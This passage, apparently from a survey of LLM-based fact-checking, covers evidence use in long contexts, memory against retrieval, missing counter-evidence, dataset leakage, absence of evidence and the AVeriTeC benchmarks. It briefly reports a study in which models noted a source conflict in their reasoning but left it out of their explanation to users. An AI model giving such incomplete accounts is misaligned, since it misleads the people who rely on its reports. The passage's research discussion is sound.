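A verdict can also fail to reflect the evidence because the judge makes poor use of a passage in the text. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the reference evidence at eleven points in unrelated filler from Wikipedia's article on llamas, with total text lengths between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in between, and it tended to fall as the text grew.

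On FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5 7B was right 62% of the time with the claim alone and 82% with the evidence alone. When the evidence was halfway through the longest text, it was right only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The filler cancelled the benefit of the evidence and apparently also disrupted the model's use of memory. This fits an earlier study cited by Jeripity Venkata, in which putting even an irrelevant passage before a question led models to disregard the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases. Larger models coped better with the filler, and Qwen3 32B was the steadiest of the five.

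The judges in this experiment had to choose between supported and refuted, so the results can't show whether they would have abstained when they failed to use the evidence. Real search results are also more distracting than an article about llamas because they share names and topics with the claim.

Keeping the evidence set short avoids much of the loss that occurs when evidence sits in a long text. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), three models used evidence much less as the surrounding text grew to about 32,000 tokens. Given only the retrieved evidence, two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models kept nearly all of its benefit at every length, but Gemma 3 12B did not. A short evidence set also makes it easier to interpret removal tests, which check whether deleting a passage changes the verdict. If a judge overlooks a passage in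 a long text, deleting it will not change the verdict, whether or not the judge has memorised the answer.

### Whether memory should count

The main argument for making a judge ignore its memory is that readers should be able to check the grounds for a verdict. If a judge answers from memory and attaches a citation, the citation misleads readers, because the verdict would have been the same without it. Professional fact-checkers want explanations that others can replicate and verify, according to research that Pavlíček and colleagues cite. Memory also goes out of date, and Deng and colleagues point out that it can include errors from the training data. Both problems are serious in fact-checking, because many claims are about recent events and others repeat popular misconceptions that may appear many times in the training data.

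Much of what a model has memorised is true, however, and discarding it loses correct verdicts. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues argue in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) that retrieval is slow, depends on the quality of the search and leaves the model's own knowledge largely unused. Their method, INTRA, estimates whether a claim is true from the model's internal activity as it processes the claim. They tested it on nine datasets and measured its ROC-AUC, which amounts to the probability of rating a random true claim as more credible than a random false one.

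| Model | INTRA, no retrieval | Same model with five search snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69.5% | 76.5% |

GPT-4.1 reached 84.0% when asked directly, without retrieval. So one small model can do as well from memory as with a basic search, and a large model can do better from memory than a small model with search. There is no result for GPT-4.1 with search, so it is unclear how much retrieval adds to a strong model. Vazhentsev and colleagues also suspect that some of the simpler datasets have leaked into training data. Most importantly, INTRA outputs only a score, with no reasons or evidence that a reader could check.

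A model can rely less on memory without getting worse at reading evidence. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models whose initial training removes cues about specific people, places and things, so that they memorise fewer facts. When given evidence, they scored up to 7.8 F1 points higher on FEVER than comparable ordinary models. If that holds for larger models, ignoring memory would mainly hurt performance on claims for which the system hasn't found sufficient evidence.

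Every judge has to rely on some memory. If a passage says that Mira was born in Lyon, most readers will accept that she was born in France without a further passage about Lyon. If it says she was born in Alder, a place they have never heard of, they would need a further passage to accept the same conclusion. The definition of sufficient evidence allows for ordinary language and inference, and the boundary of what counts as ordinary is bound to be vague. A reasonable rule is that the evidence set should include any fact the intended reader would have to look up.

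Memory can also guide the search for evidence before the verdict. A model that has memorised which country Alder is in can search for a passage that confirms it, which the system can then cite. This keeps the correct verdicts for which evidence exists, and a search based on a false memory should find no support unless unreliable pages repeat the error. If the search finds nothing, the verdict should be NEI, though the system could still report what the model has memorised in a separate, clearly labelled note.

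Developers can't count on a model to add such a note unprompted. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, a Gemini model and two open models multiple-choice questions that they could reliably answer, each with a document supporting a wrong answer. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the open models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. A fact-checker that uses the model's memory at all would need to request the note in a separate field and keep that field out of the verdict.

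## Refuting a claim without counter-evidence

During the pandemic, a claim spread that making the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. No source stated the opposite, because nobody has a reason to write that a vaccine won't kill sharks until someone says it will. PolitiFact still refuted the claim by showing that it rested on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, which is harvested from sharks.

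Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, built a general argument on cases like this one (NLP is natural language processing, the field that develops these systems):

1. An automated fact-checker compares a claim with retrieved text, so it can refute the claim only if it finds counter-evidence, meaning text that directly contradicts the claim.
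2. New misinformation often has no counter-evidence. It spreads where people want information that credible sources haven't yet supplied, and the first text to contradict it may be the fact-check itself.
3. Professional fact-checkers refute such claims by finding out what they were based on and showing that the basis is unreliable, or doesn't support the claim.
4. Benchmarks that supply counter-evidence for every false claim therefore test a different task from the one fact-checkers face.

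The argument fits FEVER well. One of its false claims is that Telemundo is an English-language television network, and any page that describes the network as Spanish-language refutes it. Real misinformation is harder to refute this way. Glockner and colleagues studied how professionals do it by reading the full fact-checks of 100 false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from a similar site, Snopes. They set aside 25 that involved things like manipulated images or scam websites, and sorted the rest by the main way the fact-checker had refuted them.

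| How the fact-checker refuted the claim | Claims (of 75) | Depends on knowing the claim's source? |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's source or reasoning didn't support it | 35 | Yes |
| Traced it to a source that isn't credible, such as satire | 14 | Yes |
| Found evidence that contradicts it directly | 20 | No |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 | No |
| Relied entirely on experts' statements | 1 | No |

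Only 20 of the 75 refutations (27%) used the kind of evidence that automated systems look for. The sample is small, so the true share for these two sites could be from about 18% to 38%.

About two thirds of the refutations needed what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence is, or describes, the thing the claimant relied on. One claim was that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was really about gas extraction. A news report about a gas protest doesn't contradict the claim unless someone establishes that both texts describe the same event, since there could have been two protests. A system can't establish this by comparing the wording, because it would have to know already that the claim was false to see that the texts describe the same protest. It needs context, such as the original post with its date and pictures.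 Even that isn't always enough, because some judges reject evidence about a claim's origin.

The line between contradicting a claim and attacking its basis is less sharp than the table suggests. A complete list of the vaccine's ingredients, with nothing from sharks on it, is fairly good evidence against the shark claim, even for a reader who doesn't know where the claim came from. A system could find that list by working out what would have to be true for the claim to hold and searching for it. So a system that writes its own follow-up questions may be able to refute some of the 35 claims in the first row, though few systems did this in 2022.

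The other difficulty is that defeating someone's reason for a claim doesn't make the claim false. If the only source for "The founder of Acme was born in France" turns out to be a satirical article, the founder may still have been born there. By the definition of sufficient evidence, the verdict is then NEI, though a fact-checker might well write "false". That verdict is defensible, at least for specific and surprising claims. Another claim in the sample was that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin. Once a fact-checker has traced that to a satirical article, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for it to be true, whereas the founder could have been born in France without one.

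### Leaked evidence in fact-checking datasets

Glockner and colleagues also examined whether the evidence in 16 datasets was sufficient for the verdict and free of leaks, meaning information that existed only after someone had checked the claim. Six of the datasets, including SciFact, contain no real-world misinformation. Their makers produced false claims by methods such as altering true ones or rephrasing users' questions, which ensures that counter-evidence exists. None of the other ten met both requirements. Two had sufficient but leaked evidence, five had unleaked but insufficient evidence, and three met neither requirement.

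One of the five, UKP-Snopes, shows why it's hard to do better. Its evidence consists of passages that Snopes's fact-checkers had quoted. In 45.5% of cases, annotators couldn't say that the passage took any side, and supporting passages outnumbered refuting ones even though most of the claims were false. One would expect this if fact-checkers mostly quote the origin of a claim and then explain what is wrong with it, because the quotations look like support without the explanation.

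MultiFC, the largest of the three datasets that failed on both counts, pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with search results. Glockner and colleagues looked for results that came from fact-checking sites or contained words such as "hoax", and found them for about 70% of 16,244 misinformation claims. They then read the evidence for 100 of the claims the filter had not flagged. Of these, 32 still had leaks, and only 5 had refuting evidence and no leak.

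Models learn to use the leaks. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's six ratings from the search results alone, and tested it on 2,103 claims that had both leaked and unleaked results. It was right 57.6% of the time with the leaked results and 25.8% with the unleaked ones. On most of the ratings, a model given only the claim did at least as well as BERT did with the unleaked results, so those results seem to have given it almost no information about whether a claim was true.

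Later work has mostly accepted the criticism and tried to build cleaner data. AVeriTeC records the date of each claim so its makers can exclude evidence published afterwards. But *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out that removing a claim's own fact-check from search results isn't enough, because other organisations check the same claim and other websites repeat the verdict.

For *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) manually removed verdicts and commentary from PolitiFact's articles on 2,982 claims, including a remark that people were "mischaracterizing" an old photograph. This shortened the evidence for false claims by 25% and for true claims by 10%, so even the amount of commentary had hinted at the verdict. On the cleaned articles, the macro-F1 scores of three small models fell by an average of 22% in the paper's first version and about 11% in a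 later one. But a cleaned article still contains facts that a professional chose because they settle the claim. The article about the photograph names the photographer and gives the place and date, and finding those facts was most of the work. Such data can be used to test how well a system judges evidence, but they provide little information about whether it could have found that evidence itself.

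### When silence counts as evidence

In 5 of the 75 refutations, the fact-checkers rejected the claim mainly because they found no trustworthy evidence for it. Many automated systems forbid this. The prompt in *LLMpedia*, which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, allows "refuted" only when the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim. If the evidence does not address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". A program enforces the rule by looking for phrases such as "does not mention" in the judge's explanation, and it changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts for that reason.

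The rule keeps the judge from refuting true claims just because Wikipedia omits them, as it does most facts about most subjects. But it also makes invented things hard to refute. The same prompt asks the judge to classify each refuted claim by type of error, and one type is a thing that doesn't exist. Reference works almost never state that an invented person or prize doesn't exist, so under the rule most inventions will be marked "insufficient". On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge marked 1.2% of claims from GPT-5 mini's articles as refuted and 30.5% as insufficient. These figures don't show how many of the insufficient claims the model made up.

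Other guidelines sometimes allow annotators to refute a claim because evidence for it is missing. Aly and colleagues told FEVEROUS annotators to choose "refuted" if the claim would have misled them, given the evidence they found. Schlichtkrull and colleagues go further for AVeriTeC. Under their guidelines, "Shakira is Canadian", which FEVER's guidelines treat as NEI, may be refuted because so much has been written about her that a connection to Canada would have been mentioned. In another example, the claim was that India's central bank had banned one banknote and introduced another. The annotator established that the bank posts all its official communications on its website, then found no such announcement there.

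Their counterexample is the claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotator found no earlier curfew, which would support the claim if a lack of evidence were enough. But an older curfew might easily have left no trace online, so the right label is "not enough evidence".

What separates these cases is how likely the search was to find something if there was something to find. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the claim before the search, $d$ the probability that the search finds a report of the event if it happened, and $f$ the probability that it finds a report if the event didn't happen. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim after a search that finds nothing is

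$$
P(\text{true} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.
$$

These examples use $\pi = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$. For a central bank's announcement, $d$ might be 0.9, and finding nothing lowers the probability of the claim to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or about 0.10. For an event that seldom leaves a record online, $d$ might be 0.1, and the probability falls only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.475), or about 0.49.

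Even the first result is not overwhelming. With the threshold of 0.95 used earlier, a judge may refute a claim only if the claim's probability is 0.05 or less. With these numbers, the search would have to find a true event at least 95% of the time.

The result also depends on the prior. According to Glockner and colleagues, fewer than 10% of the claims that PolitiFact chose to check in 2021 were correct. If a system starts from $\pi = 0.1$ and runs the nearly useless search with $d = 0.1$, it ends at about 0.095, the same figure that the good search produced from an even start. The search barely changed the probability, so the system would be calling the claim false because claims of that sort usually are. If a verdict is supposed to rest on evidence, the ratio $(1-d)/(1-f)$ is a better measure because it leaves out the prior. It is 0.11 for the good search and 0.95 for the nearly useless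 one.

### What a system must know about its own search

To count missing evidence against a claim, a system needs to estimate $d$, the probability that it would find evidence if the claim were true. This is the product of three probabilities: that someone recorded the event, that the record is in the collection the system searches, and that the search finds it. If these are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, $d$ is 0.46, and finding nothing lowers the claim's probability from 0.5 to only 0.36.

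For political claims and an ordinary web search, the last two chances may be much lower. Singh and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than 10% of the web domains PolitiFact cites for a claim appear in Bing's first 50 results. They also judged about 41% of a sample of PolitiFact's sources hard for a program to read, because of obstacles such as paywalls, tables and scripts.

Repeating a search helps only if the new attempt could find evidence that the old one missed. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites experiments by Oaksford and Hahn in which people found a lack of evidence more convincing after many attempts to find some. But if a search engine doesn't index the central bank's website, ten differently worded queries are little more informative than one.

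The false-report rate $f$ matters more when the search finds a report than when it finds none. In the 100 MultiFC claims that Glockner and colleagues read, 35 had search results that repeated the misinformation. With $f$ at 0.35 instead of 0.05, silence from the good search still lowers the claim's probability to 0.13, but finding a report raises it only to 0.72 instead of 0.95.

A system can do without these estimates when the source is a complete list. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. Let $S(q)$ be everything a question asks about and $S(E)$ everything the evidence covers. The absence of an item justifies the answer "no" only if the evidence covers $S(E)$ completely and $S(q) \subseteq S(E)$. Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The official index of all titles justifies a "no".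 The top 20 results of a keyword search don't, and neither does a complete index of the main track if the question is about all tracks.

Min and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of such cases. The two cases in each pair have the same question and listed facts and differ only in coverage, so the correct answer is "no" for one and "unknown" for the other.

| Model | Wrong "no", plain prompt | Wrong "unknown", plain prompt | Wrong "no", with the rule and reasoning | Wrong "unknown", with the rule and reasoning |
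|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 28% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 25% | 5% |

Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped all three models, which are small by 2026 standards. But they rarely recognized an incomplete source from its type alone, without a word such as "partial" in the description. With the four main prompts, they correctly answered "unknown" in at most 28% of these cases, and one model never did so with three of the prompts. This is a bad sign for fact-checking, because a set of top search results is also an incomplete source that may not be labeled as one. A developer who wants a judge to treat it as incomplete should probably say so in the prompt.

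A system should also record where it looked. *GroundEval* (2026) tests this in AI agents that work with company records. One question is whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. Nobody did, but an agent that answers "no" gets little credit unless it checked the places where such a report would have been. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), human annotators who found nothing in a medical database after three minutes labelled the claim unverifiable, then rated how confident they were that a longer search would find something.

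A program could get a firmer estimate of $d$, the chance that its search finds evidence for a true claim, by testing the search on claims already known to be true. If it finds 90 of 100 announcements that the central bank made, $d$ is about 0.9 for that bank's announcements. That estimate won't apply to claims about other subjects, such as curfews in Kenya.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Professional fact-checkers don't agree on what to call a claim that nobody has proved or disproved. PolitiFact has six ratings, from True to Pants on Fire, and none of them means unproven. Under the burden of proof, one of its published principles, people who make factual claims are accountable for their words. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking*, the writer of a PolitiFact article recommends a rating, and a panel of editors applies the principles to decide it.

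Snopes rates a claim *Unproven* when its staff have examined the evidence and could not reach a verdict of true or false because the evidence was inconclusive or contradictory. One example is the story that 200 Nebraska farmers kept silent at an auction so that a man could get his farm back. Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* explains that a one-word assessment of a complicated subject can mislead.

*Fact Check*, from the local news organisation Voice of San Diego, takes a position between the two. Its "Unfounded" rating is for statements that lack sufficient evidence. The stated purpose is to call out the people who make them, which the rating does without calling the statements false. The same page raises the question of what happens when evidence turns up later, which would be more awkward if the statement had been rated "false".

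Datasets that copy the organisations' verdicts also copy these differences. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that many fact-checking organisations mark a claim as refuted when no supporting evidence exists. They told AVeriTeC's annotators to label such claims "not enough evidence" regardless of the original verdict.

The burden of proof is a sensible rule for deciding whether a politician deserves criticism, but a poor one for deciding what is true. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, calling something false just because nobody has proved it is a form of bias. An automated fact-checker can address both questions by answering NEI and separately noting that the claimant offered no evidence or that the cited document doesn't contain what the claimant reported.

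### Leakage in tests on recent claims

One way to avoid leaked evidence is to remove fact-checks from the search results, but this may leave little evidence. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) describes a search for PolitiFact claims that excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any result containing words such as "debunk". The search returned nothing for 667 claims. This is roughly what Glockner and colleagues would have predicted, although the search was weak because it used only the claim itself as a query and kept ten results.

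Another approach is to test models on claims published after their training data ends, so that they can't have memorised the fact-check. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. The researchers had each model write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with the evidence in the professional article. If the two were similar enough on three measures, they flagged the claim as one the model might already be able to answer. They flagged 17.09% to 29.30% of the claims, depending on the model.

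Many new claims are about old facts. One flagged claim, that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, circulated in December 2025, but the cancellation happened in 2022. Others can be checked by combining facts that a model already has. In response to a November 2025 claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028, the models cited his birth in 2006 and the minimum age of 30 for senators. His age would prevent him from serving, but people sometimes announce runs for offices they aren't eligible to hold. The stronger reason to reject the claim is the lack of news coverage, since such an announcement would have been widely reported. A model whose training data ended before then can't know whether it was.

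He and colleagues then let the models search the web. All six scored higher on the claims flagged for them than on the rest, by up to 11.34 points of macro-F1, and the models' ranking changed. For two of the six, the difference could have been due to chance. Memory could explain the higher scores, but claims about well-documented events are also easier to look up, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. It is also uncertain what the flags measure, because GPT-4o mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, had more flagged claims than GPT-5.2, whose data runs to August 2025.

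That left 154 claims that none of the measures had flagged for any model. The best macro-F1 on these was 56%, from DeepSeek-V3.2, and the best accuracy was 64%, from Gemini 3.0 Flash. Professional fact-checkers had refuted 105 of the 154, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have been 68% accurate, higher than any of the six models. He and colleagues don't report which mistakes the models made. If many were NEI verdicts on claims that the professionals had refuted because of their source, or because a true claim would have left traces, then some of these mistakes were correct judgments of the evidence the models had.

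## Conflicting evidence in real-world claims

When a system has only three verdicts, NEI may have to cover three different situations. Readers need different information in each.

| Situation | Example | What to tell the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | The passages say that Mira, the founder of Acme, was born in Alder, but not which country Alder is in | Which fact is missing, and where the system looked for it |
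| Sources that contradict each other on one fact | One passage gives Mira's birthplace as Lyon, in France, and another as Ghent, in Belgium | Both statements, with their sources and dates, and any reason to prefer one |
| A claim whose parts receive different verdicts | A post claims that COVID-19 vaccines caused a rise in excess deaths. Deaths did rise, but the study it cites doesn't show that vaccines were the cause | The verdict on each part |

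The vaccine example, adapted from *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), also involves conflicting sources. According to a widely shared headline, the study vindicates opponents of the vaccines, but the journal that published it and several epidemiologists say it found no such causal link.

One refuted part is enough to refute a claim, so different verdicts on the parts don't always make the whole claim NEI. Under the AVeriTeC guidelines (Schlichtkrull et al.), if a claim says that one thing caused another, annotators are to label the causal link and not the separate facts. The vaccine claim is therefore refuted if the evidence contradicts the link, and NEI if the evidence merely fails to establish it.

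A claim can also have a clear verdict even when sources disagree. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* includes the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP. The share in the annotators' answers is 10%, 10.9% or 8.2%, and all three figures refute the claim.

### How AVeriTeC's annotators checked the evidence

AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims, and the evidence for each is a short list of questions and answers, with a web source for each answer. There are 2.6 questions per claim on average, and annotators found no answer to about 4% of them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a different annotator for each of these steps:

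1. One annotator takes the claim from the fact-checking article and adds any missing context. For example, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" becomes a claim about Nigeria.
2. Another writes questions, answers them from web pages published before the claim, and gives a verdict.
3. A third sees the claim with the questions and answers, but not the article, and gives a verdict with a written justification.

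If the last two annotators disagree, new people repeat steps 2 and 3. If they disagree again, the claim is dropped. About a quarter of the test claims needed the second round.

The third step tests sufficiency directly, because the annotator has to reach the verdict from the evidence alone. Dropping claims that people keep disagreeing about makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the claims whose evidence is most evenly split.

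The fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", applies when sources disagree or when a claim is true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the label with a politician's claim that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. These sources don't contradict each other, so a reader of the claim needs the later figure rather than a warning that the sources disagree.

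### What the AVeriTeC score counts

Like the FEVER score, the AVeriTeC score counts a correct verdict only if the system also found suitable evidence. On the open web, the same fact can appear on many pages, so the score compares the text of the evidence instead of looking for particular sentences. Let $R$ be the annotators' question-and-answer pairs, and let $M$ match each of them with at most one of the system's pairs, using no pair twice. The evidence score is

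$$
u = \frac{1}{|R|} \max_M \sum_{(s,r) \in M} f(s,r),
$$

where $f$ measures how similar two pairs are in wording. A claim earns a point if the verdict is correct and $u \ge 0.25$. Only the system's first ten pairs count.

Unlike FEVER's rule, this one requires matching evidence for NEI claims too. A system must produce roughly the same questions as the annotators, even when the annotators found no answers. A system that searches with different but sensible questions and correctly concludes that the evidence is insufficient can still score zero.

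For conflicting claims, the threshold can be too easy to pass. Suppose the annotators recorded two pairs, one on each side of a dispute, and a system finds a close match for one (0.6) and nothing like the other (0). Its evidence score is the average, 0.3, which passes the threshold. But the system has found only one side of the dispute, so the right verdict on its evidence is supported or refuted. The benchmark counts either verdict as wrong because the claim is labelled as conflicting.

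The similarity measure is also crude. When a second group annotated 100 of the claims from scratch, their evidence scored 0.22 on average against the original evidence, which is below the threshold. Two annotators might check the same claim differently, with one asking where South Africa ranks in Africa for alcohol consumption and the other asking how many litres the average person drinks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later found almost no correlation between the evidence score and people's ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had covered. In one case, evidence that contradicted the annotators' figures scored highly because the wording was similar.

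### Three shared tasks

In 2024, 21 teams entered the first AVeriTeC shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same hidden test claims. The winner used GPT-4o and scored 63%, compared with 11% for the organisers' baseline. The documents supplied for some claims included human fact-checks of those claims, so some of the scores may be too high.

The 2025 task, described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), had stricter limits. Models needed openly available weights, and had to run on one graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim on average. The task also had a new evidence measure, in which a language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks how many the system's evidence supports. The system must recover more than half of these facts. The new measure correlated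 at about 0.4 with people's ratings of coverage. The winning system scored 33.17%.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,297 claims that combine text with images, with the same four labels. Annotators redid 9.4% of the test claims, a smaller share than in AVeriTeC. The winning team scored 0.5455, with an evidence threshold of 0.3. The automatic scores for that team's evidence had almost no correlation with people's ratings of coverage (0.06).

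The next table gives the score within each class, from the organisers' results. Scores aren't comparable across years because the claims, the evidence measure and the permitted models all changed.

| Task | Winner, all claims | Winner, refuted | Winner, NEI | Best team, NEI | Winner, conflicting | Best team, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
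| 2025 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2026 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* states that no system in 2025 scored above 0.1 on either of the undecided classes, NEI and conflicting. Akhtar and colleagues' published table confirms this. The measure is the AVeriTeC score within each class, so a zero can mean a wrong verdict, poorly matched evidence or both. The test set had only about 42 NEI claims and 17 conflicting ones, so the winner earned points on roughly four NEI claims and one conflicting claim. Four of the seven teams earned no points in either class.

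In 2026 there were about 21 NEI claims and seven conflicting ones. The winner labelled two of the conflicting claims correctly and none of the NEI claims. The organisers' baseline came last overall but labelled about four NEI claims correctly, more than any team did.

### Why the undecided classes are hard

One reason is a lack of training examples. AVeriTeC's training set has about 280 NEI claims and 200 conflicting ones out of 3,068, and AVerImaTeC's has about 18 and six out of 793. The two classes are also too rare in the test sets to affect the ranking much. Together they made up about 15% of the claims in 2024, and a team that barred its model from using either label still came fifth.

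Annotators also disagree about the labels. In the test on 100 claims, agreement was 0.619 on a version of kappa that treats the four labels as equally likely by chance. This implies that annotators gave the same verdict on about 71% of the claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues don't break the figure down by label, so it isn't clear whether the undecided labels caused most of the disagreement.

The systems also pick a side when they shouldn't. After each of the first two shared tasks, people read evidence that the systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts on it. This avoids the problem of matching evidence, because the person and the system judge the same text. The published percentages for 2024 correspond to these counts:

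| People's verdict on the retrieved evidence | System: NEI | System: conflicting | System: refuted | System: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEI (68 cases) | 15 | 4 | 41 | 8 |
| Conflicting (28 cases) | 1 | 10 | 15 | 2 |

The systems gave a decisive verdict, usually "refuted", on 72% of the evidence that people found insufficient. The 2025 figures are similar for insufficient evidence (70%) and worse for conflicting evidence, where the systems recognised only one case in 17. The samples are small, and most of the raters were members of competing teams.

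The scoring partly explains this behaviour. In 2024 people judged the retrieved evidence insufficient in 68 of 278 cases, or 24%, but only about 9% of the test claims had NEI as their reference label. Some of this gap must come from searches that missed the evidence. Answering NEI after such a search earns nothing, as with FEVER, but here a guess of "refuted" is right for about two thirds of the claims and may earn a point if the evidence passes the threshold. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that many teams ignored the two rarer labels, and that language models tend to overuse them when given the choice. The competition therefore rewarded teams for suppressing NEI verdicts, including correct ones.

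### Choosing between sources: CoVer

CoVer tries to resolve conflicts by weighing each piece of evidence. A language model decides whether an item supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. It also rates the item from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim, how well its names, dates and numbers match, how reliable its source is, and how much factual content it has. The average of the four ratings is the item's quality, $q_i$. The system then adds up the quality on each side:

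$$
A_{\text{sup}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{supporting}} q_i, \qquad A_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{refuting}} q_i.
$$

The side with the larger total wins, and a tie counts as refuted. The model then checks whether the good-quality items on the winning side establish the claim. If they do, it makes a final check for weak support, such as a source that merely quotes a rumour. Any claim that fails either check is labelled refuted.

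Adding up the scores gives weight to repetition. Three poor sources that refute a claim, at 0.4 each, outweigh one excellent source that supports it, at 1.0. This is a weakness on social media, where false stories can spread faster than corrections, as Zhang and colleagues themselves point out.

Researchers tested CoVer on posts from X, using Community Notes, which lets users add notes to posts and rate each other's notes. The test set, ContraNote Conflict, has 33,686 posts on which some notes call the post misleading and others say it isn't. A post counts as refuted if users rated a note calling it misleading as helpful. CoVer was 86.0% accurate, but always answering "refuted" would have been right 81.5% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 76.1% for Confact, an earlier method that considers the credibility of sources. CoVer's two scores imply that it caught about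 98% of the refuted posts but accepted only about 30% of the supported ones. Confact caught 87% and accepted 66%.

The labels are a doubtful guide to truth. When two researchers read a sample of the conflicting notes, a third of the disagreements were about whether the post needed a note at all, for instance when the post was satire. Results were better on 287 claims from another dataset, CONFACT, which selects claims with opposing evidence on the web. CoVer's balanced accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 65.8% for the best of the five main comparison methods.

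None of this tests whether CoVer can recognise an unresolved conflict, because it has no verdict for one. Even when its check finds the evidence insufficient, it outputs "refuted". In a small extra experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a "partially supported" label for claims with some parts supported and others not. Accuracy was 80.6%, and macro-F1 was 68.0, slightly above the best alternative's 66.5. That label is more useful to readers than a forced choice, especially if the system also shows which part lacks support.

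### More roles or larger models

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, published in November 2026, tests the undecided classes more directly. Pavlíček and colleagues chose 300 AVeriTeC claims and deliberately included 45 NEI and 45 conflicting ones. Every system read the same mix of the annotators' answers and answers written for other claims. No system had to search for evidence, and a correct verdict counted regardless of the evidence it cited.

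They compared single judges of different sizes, a majority vote over five readings by the same judge, and a procedure they call a Tribunal. In the Tribunal, two roles separately pick out quotations that support or refute the claim. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without being told whether it was chosen to support or refute the claim. A program checks that the quotations are genuine and derives the verdict from those the auditor accepts. If the auditor accepts none, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as NEI.

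| Correct verdicts | All (300) | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | NEI (45) | Conflicting (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Judge, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 74 | 83 | 33 | 6 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B | 164 | 69 | 61 | 34 | 0 |
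| Tribunal, Qwen 27B | 156 | 50 | 71 | 35 | 0 |

The larger judges caught more of the NEI claims mainly because they gave that label more often. Qwen 27B labeled 151 claims NEI and was right on 38 (25%), while the 9B version labeled 93 and was right on 33 (35%). When they gave another verdict, the 27B model was right slightly more often, 81% of the time against 75%.

One claim labeled as supported names two men who threw bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The evidence describes the attack and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, while the larger Qwen 27B and Gemma answered NEI, which is the better answer under a strict definition of sufficiency. The experiment doesn't show that larger models are worse judges in general, because all the models ran in compressed form with their reasoning switched off, and Pavlíček and colleagues had developed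 the prompt with the 9B model.

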